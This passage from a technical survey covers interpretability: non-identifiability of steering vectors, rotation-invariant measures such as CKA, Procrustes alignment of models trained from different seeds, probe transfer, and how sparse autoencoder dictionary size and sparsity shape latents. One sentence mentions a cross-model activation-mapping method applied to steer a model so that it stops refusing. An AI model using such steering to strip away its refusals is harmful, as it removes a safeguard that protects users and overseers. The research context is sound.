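Venkatesh and Kurapath prove the result only for the linear approximation. They assume that the model is smooth enough for this approximation, that the prompts vary enough to reveal differences in the trait, and that steering has some effect. The argument also requires $J$ to have fewer independent directions than the activation has coordinates, which is harder to establish. Language models have far more possible tokens than activation coordinates, so every direction could affect the output. $J$ also differs between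 prompts, so two vectors are equivalent in general only if the same $v_0$ has no effect on any prompt. The proof does not show that such a $v_0$ exists.

As evidence, Venkatesh and Kurapath report that activations vary appreciably in only about 60 of 4,096 dimensions in a Llama model and about 130 of 2,048 in a Qwen model. These counts describe where activations usually lie, but the output could still respond strongly if someone pushed activations in a direction they rarely take. Venkatesh and Kurapath acknowledge that they did not verify the connection.

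Their experiments support a weaker conclusion. They steered both models towards five traits, such as formality and politeness, then added a random unit-length vector at right angles to $v$ and scored the texts with automatic classifiers. The average difference was about 0.12 standard deviations for Llama and 0.13 for Qwen, which is conventionally considered negligible. This is weak evidence if $v$ is much longer than the vector they added.

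A further test added a perpendicular vector of the same length as $v$ and compared the next-token scores directly. In Qwen, this changed the scores by 85% to 105% as much as steering had, and in Llama by 54% to 84% as much. Venkatesh and Kurapath stress that replacing $v$ with a random vector changed the scores even more. But if adding the perpendicular vector had left the effect of steering the same, the scores would not have changed at all.

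They also compared $v$ with the first principal component of the activations. For sentiment in Llama, the two vectors had a cosine of −0.54 but led to similar classifier scores. This is striking if both vectors steer strongly, but the scores would also be similar if neither had much effect.

Many different vectors can therefore produce similar scores for a trait, so successful steering is poor evidence that a particular vector is how the model represents that trait. No one has proven whether different vectors can have exactly the same effect on every output of a real model. Steering remains just as useful for changing behaviour.

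### What survives a change of coordinates

For rotations, the main test is whether we can compute a quantity from inner products between activations. If the rows of $X$ are activations, rotating them all gives $XR^\top$, and

$$(XR^\top)(XR^\top)^\top=XR^\top RX^\top=XX^\top.$$

Rotating the activations leaves the matrix $XX^\top$ unchanged. This matrix contains every inner product between two rows of $X$, so lengths, distances and cosines also stay the same. It also determines the non-zero eigenvalues of the covariance, so those don't change either. A subspace rotates with the data, but if we rotate both the subspace and an activation, the part of the activation inside the subspace keeps its length.

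Few of these quantities survive other invertible maps:

| Quantity | After a rotation | After any invertible linear map |
|---|---|---|
| Value of one coordinate, kurtosis | Changes | Changes |
| Inner products, distances and cosines between activations | Same | Change |
| Eigenvalues of the covariance | Same | Change |
| Subspace spanned by the largest principal components | Rotates with the data | May become a different subspace |
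| Subspace spanned by chosen directions | Rotates with the data | Moves with the map |
| Number of independent directions in the data | Same | Same |
| Output of a linear readout with adjusted weights | Same | Same |

Measures for comparing two layers or two networks differ in the same way. Centered kernel alignment (CKA), a popular measure, asks whether two layers treat the same pairs of examples as similar. For activation matrices $X$ and $Y$ with centred columns and one row per example, the linear version is

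$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\lVert Y^\top X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^\top Y\rVert_F},$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Rotating either layer, or multiplying all its activations by the same number, leaves CKA unchanged.

CKA can change considerably under an invertible map, although Cain groups it with methods that tend to remain stable under invertible maps in general. For the four activations $(1,0)$, $(-1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(0,-1)$, CKA with a rotated copy is 1, but CKA with a copy sheared by $S$ is $3/\sqrt{14}\approx0.80$. A linear layer can still extract the same information from the sheared copy as from the original. Canonical correlation analysis, which finds the linear combinations of each layer's coordinates that correlate most strongly, gives 1 in both cases.

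Cosines can also be made to survive any invertible map. Let $\Sigma$ be the average of $hh^\top$ over a data set, and replace each inner product $u^\top v$ in the cosine with $u^\top\Sigma^{-1}v$. A map $D$ turns $\Sigma$ into $D\Sigma D^\top$, and

$$(Du)^\top(D\Sigma D^\top)^{-1}(Dv)=u^\top\Sigma^{-1}v.$$

This is equivalent to whitening, a rescaling that gives the data the same spread in every direction, and Cain suggests it as one way to fix the coordinates. The result depends on the data set used to compute $\Sigma$, so the analyst must choose a data set instead of coordinates. Whitening also gives every direction the same weight, including directions in which the data hardly vary and which may contain mostly noise.

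Making a similarity measure invariant to more transformations can make it less useful. Suppose we have 500 examples and a layer with 1,000 coordinates, and the 500 activations are linearly independent. Some invertible linear map then turns them into any other 500 linearly independent activations of that size, including random ones. A measure invariant to all such maps would therefore give a trained layer and a random layer a perfect similarity score. CKA can still give them a lower score because it depends on distances and angles.

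## Training the same model again from another seed

Training a model again from a different random seed produces a different network, not just a rotated copy of the first, so a finding about one may not hold for the other. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) adds 45 training runs to Pythia, a family of small language models, with nine new seeds at each of five sizes. The seed sets both the initial weights and the order of the training data.

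*Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared the outputs of these models using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero only when two probability distributions are identical. The models became more alike while they were learning how common each word is, grew apart as they began to use context, and then slowly converged again. Larger models converged faster. The smallest models ended training about as far apart as they started, and for rare words the final differences were larger than the initial ones.

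### Finding the best rotation

To compare the insides of two models, we can run both on the same text and look for a rotation that turns one set of activations into the other. Let $X$ and $Y$ hold the activations of the two models at the same layer, with one row per token and columns centred on zero. Orthogonal Procrustes alignment finds

$$R=\arg\min_{O^\top O=I}\lVert XO-Y\rVert_F,$$

where $O$ may be any rotation or reflection. Expanding the square gives

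$$\lVert XO-Y\rVert_F^2=\lVert X\rVert_F^2+\lVert Y\rVert_F^2-2\operatorname{tr}(O^\top X^\top Y),$$

so only the last term depends on $O$. The singular value decomposition writes $X^\top Y$ as $U\Sigma V^\top$, where $U$ and $V$ are orthogonal and $\Sigma$ is diagonal with no negative entries. The trace then equals $\operatorname{tr}(V^\top O^\top U\,\Sigma)$. The matrix $V^\top O^\top U$ is orthogonal, so none of its diagonal entries can exceed 1, and the trace is largest when that matrix is the identity. The solution is therefore $R=UV^\top$.

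For example, suppose two inputs give the activations $(2,0)$ and $(0,1)$ in one model and $(0,2)$ and $(-1,0)$ in the other. If we skip the centring, the formula gives a quarter turn, which maps the first pair exactly onto the second. Real activations never match exactly, and the formula returns a rotation even for two unrelated data sets, so we also have to check how closely the rotated activations match those of the other model.

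### Using one model's SAE on another

*Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026) tested whether an SAE trained on one model works on another model that differs only in its seed. It used a 104,000-parameter toy transformer that tracks nested brackets, and nine Pythia models with 70 million parameters each. The main measure was explained variance, which is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for always guessing the average activation.

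Applied directly to another model, the SAE usually did worse than guessing the average. McCann then fitted one rotation per layer and pair of models, using a single batch of text, and applied the same SAE to the rotated activations. This restored most of the explained variance:

| Measurement | Toy model | Pythia-70m |
|---|---|---|
| Explained variance without rotation | Negative at every internal site | −2.11 to 0.75 |
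| Explained variance after rotation | 0.976 to 0.990 | 0.85 to 0.99 |
| Explained variance on Gaussian noise | 0.94 to 0.98 | – |
| Correlation of latents without rotation | 0.03 to 0.51 | 0.01 to 0.08 |
| Correlation of latents after rotation | 0.27 to 0.74 | 0.25 to 0.44 |

The noise control makes the recovery much less impressive. McCann gave the toy model's SAE random Gaussian vectors with the same mean and covariance as the real activations. These vectors contain no information about brackets, yet the SAE reconstructed them almost as well as the rotated activations. *Features of SAEs are universal*, McCann's summary of the study, uses this control to show how badly the SAE fails without a rotation. The control also shows that an SAE can score above 0.9 as long as its input varies in the right directions by the right amounts. A rotation can produce such input by aligning the directions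 in which the two models' activations vary most, even if the individual features differ.

The correlations are a better test of whether the features carry over. McCann compared each latent's activations on the two models across the same tokens. In Pythia, rotation raised the average correlation from almost zero to between 0.25 and 0.44, depending on the layer, and between 15% and 51% of latents reached a correlation of 0.5. McCann concludes that rotation accounts for most of the difference between the models. That seems too strong, since even a correlation of 0.44 means only about 19% of the variance is shared.

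McCann also argues that the fitted rotations are uniformly random. For a rotation in $d$ dimensions,

$$\lVert R-I\rVert_F^2=2d-2\operatorname{tr}(R),$$

and the trace of a random rotation is close to zero, so its distance from the identity should be about $\sqrt{2d}$. For Pythia, with $d=512$, this is 32.00, and the fitted rotations averaged 31.99. Their eigenvalues also looked like those of random rotations. Since training with Adam can privilege the coordinate axes, one might have expected the models to differ mainly in how they number those axes. But the nearest renumbering was 29.6 away from the fitted rotation, about as far as for a random one. This is good evidence that the same coordinate means different things in different models. It isn't evidence that the models differ only by a rotation, because fitting a rotation between two unrelated sets of random vectors would also give a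 random-looking result.

Another of McCann's results is hard to reconcile with random rotations. McCann trained a separate SAE on each Pythia model and compared the dictionaries without rotating them. In the middle layers, at least 99% of latent directions had a counterpart with a cosine above 0.5, and the best matches averaged 0.91 to 0.93. McCann explains this by saying that the decoders agree while the encoders read from rotated coordinates. But an SAE's encoder and decoder use the same coordinates, so rotating the activations should affect both. In 512 dimensions, a direction's best match among 4,096 random ones would usually have a cosine below 0.2. The SAEs may have started from the same random directions and moved little during training. If so, the dictionaries would match regardless of what the models had learned.

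Coordinates can also change within a single training run. McCann compared an early and a final checkpoint of one Pythia model at one layer. The final checkpoint's SAE explained 0.91 of the variance in that checkpoint's activations. Transfer between the checkpoints scored −0.86 without a rotation and 0.73 with one. McCann stresses that this is a single comparison, but it is a reason not to assume that a direction found early in training keeps its meaning.

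### Moving steering vectors between models

A steering vector from one model can also fail in another. McCann built three vectors in one Pythia model, for sentiment, names and the size of numbers, and added them unchanged to the others. Measured by KL divergence, they altered the other models' output distributions 1.8 to 10 times as much as the original's. McCann calls this "inverted" transfer, but KL divergence measures the size of a change and not its direction, so these results don't show that the vectors had the opposite effect.

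A vector for bracket depth did transfer between the toy models without a rotation, but those models shared the same frozen input and output weights, which fixed the direction that represents depth at the output. Independently trained models don't share these weights.

The obvious remedy is to rotate a steering vector before using it in a model trained from another seed. The abstract of *Polymorphism Is Rotation* states that a Procrustes fit transfers steering vectors, but the paper's experiments used only unrotated ones. *Features of SAEs are universal* lists the improvement from rotation as a prediction.

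Better evidence comes from studies that transfer vectors between different language models. *Atlas-Alignment* (2025) compared several ways of translating the vectors and found that orthogonal Procrustes worked best at every layer. Vectors translated this way scored on average 5.6 points lower on faithfulness, the study's measure of steering performance, than vectors built in the receiving model. *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (2025) used a general linear map, fitted to the two models' output matrices, because the models had different widths. In most cases, vectors from Llama 3 models with 1 and 3 billion parameters had similar effects in the 8-billion-parameter version.

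*Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps* (2026) translates the activation instead of the steering vector. To suppress refusals, it maps an activation into the other model's space, adds the steering vector there, and maps the resulting change back. If the map back is linear, this has the same effect as translating the vector. These methods let a steering vector from one model be used in another, but very different vectors can steer a model similarly, so successful transfer doesn't show that two models represent a concept in the same way.

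### Similar outputs from unrelated frames

If two models were rotated copies of each other, a single rotation would align all their layers, because the layers share the residual stream. *Off-Axis, On Purpose* (Oskin, 2026) tests this by training 12-layer transformers with 125 million parameters and comparing their frames, which are the sets of directions that represent concepts at each layer.

Oskin aligned two models from different seeds by their read-outs, the directions that the output matrix uses to score tokens. The read-outs matched fairly well, with an $R^2$ of 0.81, where 1 is a perfect match. But the concept frames were on average 89.7° apart, compared with 91.4° for a random orientation and about 20° for repeated measurements within one model. The two models therefore weren't rotated copies of each other. Their middle layers could still match under a different rotation, and McCann's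 method allows for that by fitting each layer separately.

McCann's toy models had almost identical outputs, with a KL divergence of at most 0.0002, but they weren't rotated copies either. Their weights remained far apart even after a search over rotations, neuron orders and other function-preserving changes. McCann also used the effects of ablating ten components in one model to predict the effects in another. The correlation was 0.52 to 0.69, so one model was only a rough guide to which components matter in the other.

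Because training does not settle the frame, Oskin tried choosing it in advance. The experiment drew a random set of axes $B$ for each run and added a penalty for correlations between a layer's coordinates along those axes. If $P_\ell$ is the matrix of these correlations at layer $\ell$, computed from second moments, the penalty is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{frame}}=\sum_{\ell}\sum_{i\ne j}(P_\ell)_{ij}^2,$$

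summed over the first six layers. In two dimensions, activations with variances 4 and 1 along the chosen axes, and no correlation, have a penalty of zero. If we rotate them by 45 degrees, both variances become 2.5 and the correlation becomes 0.6, so the penalty rises to $2\times0.6^2=0.72$. Using correlations prevents the model from lowering the penalty just by making one direction very large.

Seven of eight runs produced usable models, which adopted the chosen axes. A measure of the remaining correlations was 3 to 28 times lower along these axes than along other random axes. The difference remained after Oskin removed the five directions with the most variance, so it did not depend on a few dominant directions. Accuracy on two language benchmarks stayed within the range of ordinary models, while perplexity, a measure of prediction error, rose from 19.1 to 19.5. Oskin also inserted a fixed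 rotation halfway through the network and required the first half to stay at right angles to the read-out, so the experiment doesn't show that the penalty would work alone.

Oskin suggests that models trained with the same axes could be compared without an alignment step. The experiment did not test this, since each run had its own axes. The penalty also stays the same if two axes swap places or one changes sign. Two models with the same $B$ could therefore put the same feature on different axes, and comparing them would still require matching the axes.

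### What identical outputs guarantee

For the final layer, there is a mathematical guarantee if two models agree exactly. Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, consider two models that turn their final activations, $h(x)$ and $h'(x)$, into output scores with matrices $W$ and $W'$. Suppose that the scores are equal for every input:

$$W'h'(x)=Wh(x).$$

Suppose also that both models have $d$ final coordinates, that the activations $h(x)$ span all $d$ dimensions, and that both matrices have rank $d$. We can then pick $d$ outputs whose rows in each matrix are linearly independent. Writing $W_d$ and $W'_d$ for those rows, we can solve for the second model's activation:

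$$h'(x)=(W'_d)^{-1}W_d\,h(x).$$

The same invertible matrix works for every input. If the read-outs have bias terms, the activations may also differ by a constant shift, which makes the map affine. A similar result holds when only the output probabilities are equal, if the output matrix meets a slightly stronger condition. The models may otherwise have different architectures and weights.

This matters for probes, which are small models that researchers train to read a property, such as sentiment, from activations. A linear probe computes $w^\top h+b$. If $h'=Ah+c$, the probe with weights $A^{-\top}w$ and bias $b-w^\top A^{-1}c$ gives the same score from $h'$. So if a linear probe can read sentiment from one model's final layer, another linear probe can read it equally well from the other model's final layer. But a probe restricted to coordinate 7 may work in only one of the models. The angle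 between two concepts may also differ between the models, because $A$ need not be a rotation.

Lee and Kondor prove that, under their definition of a simple family, the only families of probes that every affine map leaves unchanged are the polynomials up to a given degree. Linear probes have degree 1, but some tasks can require degree 2, such as telling whether two hidden yes-or-no features are equal. On a synthetic version of that task, a linear probe was right 50% of the time and a quadratic one 100%. Affine maps do change the family of quadratic probes that use only a few chosen products of coordinates. When Lee and Kondor changed the coordinates but kept the same 50 terms, such a probe did far worse than guessing the average.

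Lee and Kondor also transferred probes from Qwen-2.5-7B to Mistral-7B, two language models from different families, without any labels for Mistral. They aligned the models using unlabelled text and kept only the directions that the probes use. The transferred probe ranked a random toxic text above a random non-toxic one 93% of the time, compared with 98% in the original model. For jailbreak attempts, the figure fell from 97% to 67%. The theorem does not cover this case, since the two models give different outputs. Lee and Kondor acknowledge that it doesn't cover earlier layers either.

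### When models only nearly agree

Retrained models don't produce identical outputs, so in practice we need to know whether similar outputs imply similar activations. They do if we measure similarity by the scores the model computes before converting them to probabilities. Lee and Kondor prove that if the average squared difference between two models' scores is at most $\varepsilon^2$, then some linear map aligns their final activations with an average squared error of at most $\varepsilon^2/\sigma^2$. Here $\sigma$ is the smallest singular value of the second model's output matrix, which is the least that the matrix stretches any unit vector. If $\sigma$ is 0.1, a root-mean-square score difference of 0.01 allows a root-mean-square alignment error of up to 0.1.

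Similar probabilities are much weaker evidence that two models have similar activations. Suppose one model gives three labels the probabilities 0.9998, 0.0001 and 0.0001, while another gives them 0.9998, 0.00019 and 0.00001. The KL divergence is below 0.0002, but the log-probability of the third label differs by 2.3. Differences in the probabilities of unlikely labels barely affect the divergence, but they can reflect large differences in the activations.

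Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, prove that two models can have an arbitrarily small KL divergence while no linear map comes close to aligning their final activations. In their construction, each label has a cluster of activations near its own output vector. The second model rearranges the clusters and their output vectors together. It still gives each cluster the right label, but the next most likely labels change. Lengthening the output vectors makes those other labels less likely. As the length rose from 3 to 18, the divergence fell from 0.89 to 0.0001, while the average canonical correlation, which is 1 for a perfect linear match, never exceeded 0.001.

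A similar rearrangement appeared in two separately trained image classifiers whose final representations had only two coordinates. The truck cluster lay between cars and ships in one model and between cars and horses in the other. Their test losses were almost the same (1.19 and 1.18), and the average canonical correlation was 0.55. However, the KL divergence between the models was about 1.1, so they are a better example of equal performance than of nearly equal outputs.

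A small enough KL divergence does give a guarantee if no probability falls below some minimum $\tau$. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, prove that the average squared difference in centred scores is then at most

$$\frac{4(\log\tau)^2}{\tau}$$

times the KL divergence. A language model with 50,000 possible tokens must give at least one of them a probability of 1/50,000 or less, so this factor is at least 23 million. The guarantee is therefore useless for comparing real language models.

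The problem also arises in distillation, where developers train a student model to imitate a teacher. Nielsen and colleagues trained image models to match either the teacher's probabilities, using KL divergence, or its scores. Students trained on probabilities could match the teacher's predictions and still lose concepts that a linear probe could read in the teacher. Training on scores preserved those concepts better.

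Larger models may depend less on the seed. In the 2025 study, Nielsen and colleagues trained small networks of different widths on synthetic data with 20 seeds each, and the wider networks had more similar outputs and activations across seeds. Fehlauer and colleagues found a similar trend for the outputs of language models, but their largest model had only 410 million parameters. McCann's method would take little compute to apply to models with more than 10 billion parameters, but McCann did not test any that large.

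## The size of a sparse autoencoder's dictionary

Even when a network's weights and coordinates are fixed, anyone training an SAE on it must choose how many latents the dictionary will have. Different sizes produce different latents.

Leask and colleagues use coloured shapes to show why a larger dictionary can combine separate features into one latent. Suppose a network represents each coloured shape as the sum of a colour direction and a shape direction, and all these directions have length one and are at right angles to each other. With three colours and three shapes, a dictionary of six latents can have one for each colour and each shape, so a blue square activates two. A dictionary of nine latents can have one for each combination, so a blue square activates only one. Both dictionaries reconstruct every activation perfectly, but the larger one has a lower sparsity penalty. If the penalty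 counts active latents, it falls from 2 to 1. If it adds up activation values, and every latent's direction has length one, it falls from 2 to $\sqrt2\approx1.41$. Training therefore favours a "blue square" latent, even though the network represents colour and shape separately.

### Composition, splitting and absorption

Larger dictionaries lead to feature composition, in which one latent combines concepts that could occur separately, and to feature splitting, in which several narrow latents replace a broad one. With 512 latents, Bricken and colleagues found one that was active on base64, a way of writing binary data as letters, digits and a few symbols. With 4,096 latents, they found three. One was more active on letters, another was more active on digits, and the third was active on base64 that decodes to ordinary text. With 16,384 latents, they found many more.

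Splitting can be informative, since nobody had thought to look for a latent that picks out encoded text. Feature absorption is more troublesome, because it leaves a broad latent in place but with gaps. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, introduced the term and traced the effect to concepts that form a hierarchy. For example, the word "short" always starts with S. Let $s$ be the direction for "starts with S" and $t$ the direction for whatever else is specific to "short", both of length one and at right angles. The activation for "short" is then $s+t$. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, describes a family of two-latent SAEs with

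$$z_1=\mathrm{ReLU}\big((s-\delta t)^\top a\big),\qquad z_2=\mathrm{ReLU}(t^\top a),\qquad \hat a=z_1\,s+z_2\,(t+\delta s),$$

where $\delta$ runs from 0 to 1. On "short", $z_1=1-\delta$ and $z_2=1$, so the reconstruction is $s+t$ for every $\delta$. The sum of the activation values is $2-\delta$, which is lowest at $\delta=1$. There, the "starts with S" latent is silent on "short", and the "short" latent supplies both directions. (If we also require directions of length one, the sum still falls, from 2 to 1.41.)

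Chanin and colleagues found such a case in the language model Gemma 2 2B, using an SAE with about 16,000 latents from the public Gemma Scope collection. One latent seemed to detect words that start with S, but it did not activate on "short", which the model can spell. A latent for "short" activated instead. Its direction was only slightly aligned with that of a linear probe for the letter S (a cosine of 0.12, about a fifth of the main latent's). But it activated about five times as strongly as the main latent does on other S words, so it contributed a similar amount along the probe's direction. Ablating it sharply lowered the model's score for the correct letter, and this effect disappeared when they first removed the part of the latent's direction that lay along the probe's.

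Chanin and colleagues detected absorption in every SAE they tested, and the rate rose with both dictionary size and sparsity. The measured rates depend on hand-picked thresholds and cover only first-letter spelling, though the researchers think these rates underestimate the problem.

Making the dictionary smaller does not solve the problem. The survey describes an opposite error called hedging, in which an SAE with fewer latents than there are features merges features that tend to occur together.

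### Moving latents between dictionaries

Leask and colleagues asked whether any dictionary size gives what they call canonical units, which are unique, complete (nothing is missing) and atomic (none can be broken down further). They trained eight SAEs on the residual stream at layer 8 of GPT-2 small, each with twice as many latents as the one before, from 768 to 98,304. They also used two Gemma Scope SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, with 16,384 and 32,768 latents.

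To test completeness, they invented SAE stitching. Because each latent adds its own contribution to the reconstruction, we can move individual latents from one SAE to another. The procedure has four steps:

1. For each latent in the larger SAE, find the highest cosine similarity between its direction and any direction in the smaller SAE.
2. Call the latent "novel" if this value is below a threshold, and a "reconstruction latent" otherwise. The threshold was 0.7 for GPT-2 and 0.4 for Gemma.
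3. Add the novel latents to the smaller SAE.
4. Link each reconstruction latent to every latent in the smaller SAE that it resembles closely enough, then swap each linked group for its counterpart.

The swap is necessary because only adding a reconstruction latent would often count the same information twice. After all four steps, the smaller SAE has become the larger one.

The dictionary of the SAE with 768 latents was incomplete. The SAE with 1,536 latents had 657 novel latents, and adding them all to the smaller SAE cut its reconstruction error by almost 10%. One of them was active on "make sure", while the closest latent in the smaller SAE, with a cosine similarity of only 0.35, was active on words like "suggest" and "note".

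An earlier account by Bussmann and Leask, in *Stitching SAEs of different sizes*, shows how cleanly the threshold separates the two groups. They added each latent on its own and checked whether the error rose or fell:

| Latents of the larger SAE | Error fell | Error rose |
|---|---|---|
| Novel | 628 | 29 |
| Reconstruction | 281 | 598 |

Almost all the novel latents helped, but so did about a third of those classified as repeating old information. Bussmann and Leask call the threshold "somewhat arbitrary", so the exact share of novel latents means little, but the conclusion that the smaller SAE lacks information doesn't depend on it.

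Nor is the difference mainly a matter of random seeds. When Leask and colleagues compared two SAEs of the same size, 94% of latents had a counterpart with a cosine above 0.7, compared with 57% between the two sizes above. (The overlap between seeds falls as dictionaries grow.)

Swapping groups of reconstruction latents nearly always reduced the number of active latents. Some latents in the larger SAE each resembled several in the smaller one, as "blue square" resembles both "blue" and "square". This suggested that larger SAEs contain compositions of simpler latents.

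To test this, Leask and colleagues trained a meta-SAE, which is an SAE trained on the directions of another SAE's latents. It used 2,304 meta-latents to describe the 49,152 directions of a GPT-2 SAE, with about four meta-latents for each direction. The latent for Albert Einstein broke down into meta-latents for science, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words starting with a capital E. Given only the descriptions of a latent's meta-latents, GPT-4o-mini picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time. The meta-latents also resembled the latents of an ordinary SAE of similar size.

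The meta-SAE explained 55% of the variance in the directions, far more than chance, since the best four of 2,304 random directions would explain roughly 8% of a random direction in GPT-2's 768 dimensions. Some of the 45% that the meta-SAE left unexplained may be specific to Einstein. According to the survey, the meta-SAE was only used to reconstruct weights, which doesn't test how the model behaves. The result shows that many latents share components, but not that GPT-2 assembles "Einstein" from those components or that the meta-latents are themselves atomic.

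### One model read at two sizes

The latents of a small dictionary can give a reader a different view of a model than those of a large one. The table's second row comes from *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025), which studied a small transformer trained on children's stories. The other rows come from Bussmann and Leask.

| Model | Smaller dictionary | Larger dictionary |
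|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 768 latents: one for weekdays | 49,152 latents: separate ones for single days, such as Monday |
| Children's-story model | 300 latents: one for female words, including "she", "Lily" and "Sue" | 1,000 latents: one for female words that is silent on "Lily" and "Sue", which have their own |
| GPT-2 small | 768 latents: none for "make sure" | 1,536 latents: one for "make sure" |

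A reader of the smaller dictionaries would conclude that GPT-2 has a general concept of weekdays and that the story model treats "Lily" as a female name. The larger dictionaries suggest that GPT-2 represents each day separately and that "Lily" is a special case. Yet each pair of dictionaries describes the same activations. Bussmann and Leask note that the weekday latent lies close to the average of the single-day latents, so the general direction can still be recovered from the larger dictionary, although a reader who looks at one latent at a time would miss it.

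So if "represent" means that the SAE has a latent for a concept, the answer to "does the model represent X?" can change with dictionary size. The missing "make sure" latent shows why the absence of a latent is weak evidence that the model doesn't represent a concept. A linear probe trained on labelled examples is a better test of whether the model's activations contain the concept. In Chanin and colleagues' experiments, no SAE latent identified first letters as well as a probe did. However, a probe shows only that the information can be read from the activations, not that the model uses it.

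Dictionary size can also distort comparisons between models. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) found that a smaller share of latents had a specialised function in Llama-3.1-8B than in Gemma-2-9B. But the Llama SAE had twice as many latents (32,768 versus 16,384). According to the paper, splitting one latent into two spreads its effect over both, so both may fall below the test's threshold. Some of the difference between the models may therefore come from their SAEs.

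### The sparsity level

Researchers also choose the average number of latents active on each token, written $L_0$. Some SAEs fix it directly, and others control it through the weight $\lambda$ on the sparsity penalty. Papers usually treat this choice as a trade-off in which a lower $L_0$ makes activations easier to read and a higher one makes the reconstruction more accurate. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, argue that a wrong value also changes what the latents represent.

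A simple case shows how. Suppose feature 1 is present, feature 0 accompanies it with probability $q$, and the SAE may activate only one latent. If that latent represents feature 1 alone, the expected squared error is $q$. If its direction also includes $c$ times feature 0, the error is

$$q(1-c)^2+(1-q)c^2,$$

which is smallest at $c=q$, where it equals $q(1-q)$. With $q=0.5$, mixing in half of feature 0 halves the error. The better reconstruction comes from the latent that mixes two concepts.

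Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested this on artificial data, where they knew the true features. With 50 features, 11 of them active on average, an SAE with $L_0=11$ recovered them all. At $L_0=5$, every latent mixed features, and the trained SAE's error was 2.73, lower than the 4.88 of an SAE built from the correct features with the same $L_0$. They also prove that below the true $L_0$ the correct dictionary is not a local minimum of the expected error, so training moves away from it. At $L_0=18$ the SAE also mixed features, but many latents remained correct.

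Nobody knows the true $L_0$ of a language model, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso use the average absolute cosine between pairs of latents as a guide, since latents that mix the same features point in similar directions. In the artificial data, this average was lowest at the true $L_0$. In SAEs with 32,768 latents trained on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, it rose sharply once $L_0$ dropped below about 200. Probes that use only a few latents also worked best at an $L_0$ near 200. Many public SAEs have an $L_0$ below 100, including all those in Leask and colleagues' study (35 to 44).

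This is good evidence that many SAEs are too sparse, but weaker evidence that there is a single correct $L_0$. For one layer of Gemma, the average cosine was almost flat over a wide range of $L_0$. At $L_0=750$, the SAE seemed too sparse for some latents and not sparse enough for others. In the earlier absorption study, the latents that identified first letters best came from SAEs with an $L_0$ of 25 to 50 in the first half of Gemma's layers and 50 to 100 in the second half. That study used different SAEs and a different task, so the best $L_0$ may depend on which concepts someone wants to find.

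### Nested dictionaries

Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues try to avoid choosing between a small and a large dictionary. Their Matryoshka SAE, named after Russian nesting dolls, puts the latents in a fixed order and trains several dictionary sizes at once. If $\hat a^{(m)}$ is the reconstruction from the first $m$ latents only, training minimises

$$\mathcal L=\sum_{m\in\mathcal M}\lVert a-\hat a^{(m)}\rVert^2,$$

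plus a term that revives inactive latents. Here $\mathcal M$ is the set of sizes, and the SAE limits the number of active latents directly. Suppose "starts with S" is among the first latents and "short" comes later. If the "starts with S" latent were silent on "short", the smallest dictionary would reconstruct that word badly, because it cannot use the later latent. Absorption no longer comes free.

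For Gemma 2 2B, Bussmann and colleagues used 65,536 latents with nested dictionaries of 2,048, 6,144, 14,336 and 30,720. They compared the result with BatchTopK, a standard SAE that keeps the largest activations across a batch of tokens. At an average of 40 active latents:

| Measure | Matryoshka | BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Latents needed per first letter | 1 | 3 |
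| Variance explained | 70% | 72% |

In the story model, a Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 latents had separate latents for "Lily" and "Sue" and still had one that covered female names without gaps. As the dictionary grew from about 4,000 to 65,000 latents, Matryoshka SAEs improved or held steady on almost every measure, while other designs often got worse. Matryoshka SAEs took about 50% longer to train.

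Matryoshka SAEs greatly reduce absorption for a small loss in reconstruction, which shows that much of the damage from a larger dictionary comes from the training objective. But the researcher still has to choose the nested sizes, and *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* notes that nesting imposes a hierarchy whether or not the model uses one. Finding a general and a specific latent in a Matryoshka SAE is therefore poor evidence that the model itself is organised in levels.

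Nesting can also lead an SAE to omit specific concepts. *HiPACE* (2026) considers an SAE that already has a latent for the general concept and adds a penalty $\lambda$ to the loss for each active latent. If the specific part of an activation has length $\alpha$, leaving it out adds $\alpha^2$ to the reconstruction error. Activating the specific latent therefore lowers the loss only when $\lambda<\alpha^2$, and under a larger penalty the SAE omits the detail. The argument assumes that the first latent matches the general concept, which requires further conditions on the data or the training.

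### Is there a right size?

Bricken and colleagues conjectured that there is an ideal set of "true features" that an SAE would find if its dictionary were large enough. Smaller dictionaries would describe roughly the same features in less detail. If so, the exact size would matter less, and a small dictionary could serve as a summary of a large model. Some of the finer distinctions in larger dictionaries do match differences in what the model predicts. After a digit in base64, their model predicts something other than a digit, because two digits in a row would usually have formed a single token. The latent for digits reflects this, unlike the latent for letters.

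An SAE's latents can keep multiplying after there are no more features to find. The survey describes a test by Makelov and colleagues on artificial data with only two true features, the centres of two round clusters in 100 dimensions. Over a wide range of penalty weights, a dictionary of 1,000 randomly constructed latents had a lower combined penalty and error than the best dictionary of two. The extra latents can presumably capture some of the scatter around each centre. Splitting therefore doesn't show that a model makes finer distinctions.

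An SAE can fail to recover the true features even when its dictionary is the correct size. In another experiment in the survey, Korznikov and colleagues generated data from 3,200 random directions and trained SAEs with exactly 3,200 latents. When all features were equally common, an SAE that keeps a fixed number of latents per input recovered 99.9% of the directions. BatchTopK recovered only three, and a Matryoshka SAE did about as badly. *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (2026) reports 200 training runs on artificial data in which some features occur only alongside others. None recovered the full dictionary, despite near-perfect reconstruction. Those runs covered only 10 of the 165 planned combinations of settings, but they add to the evidence that an SAE can reconstruct its inputs well without finding the right features.

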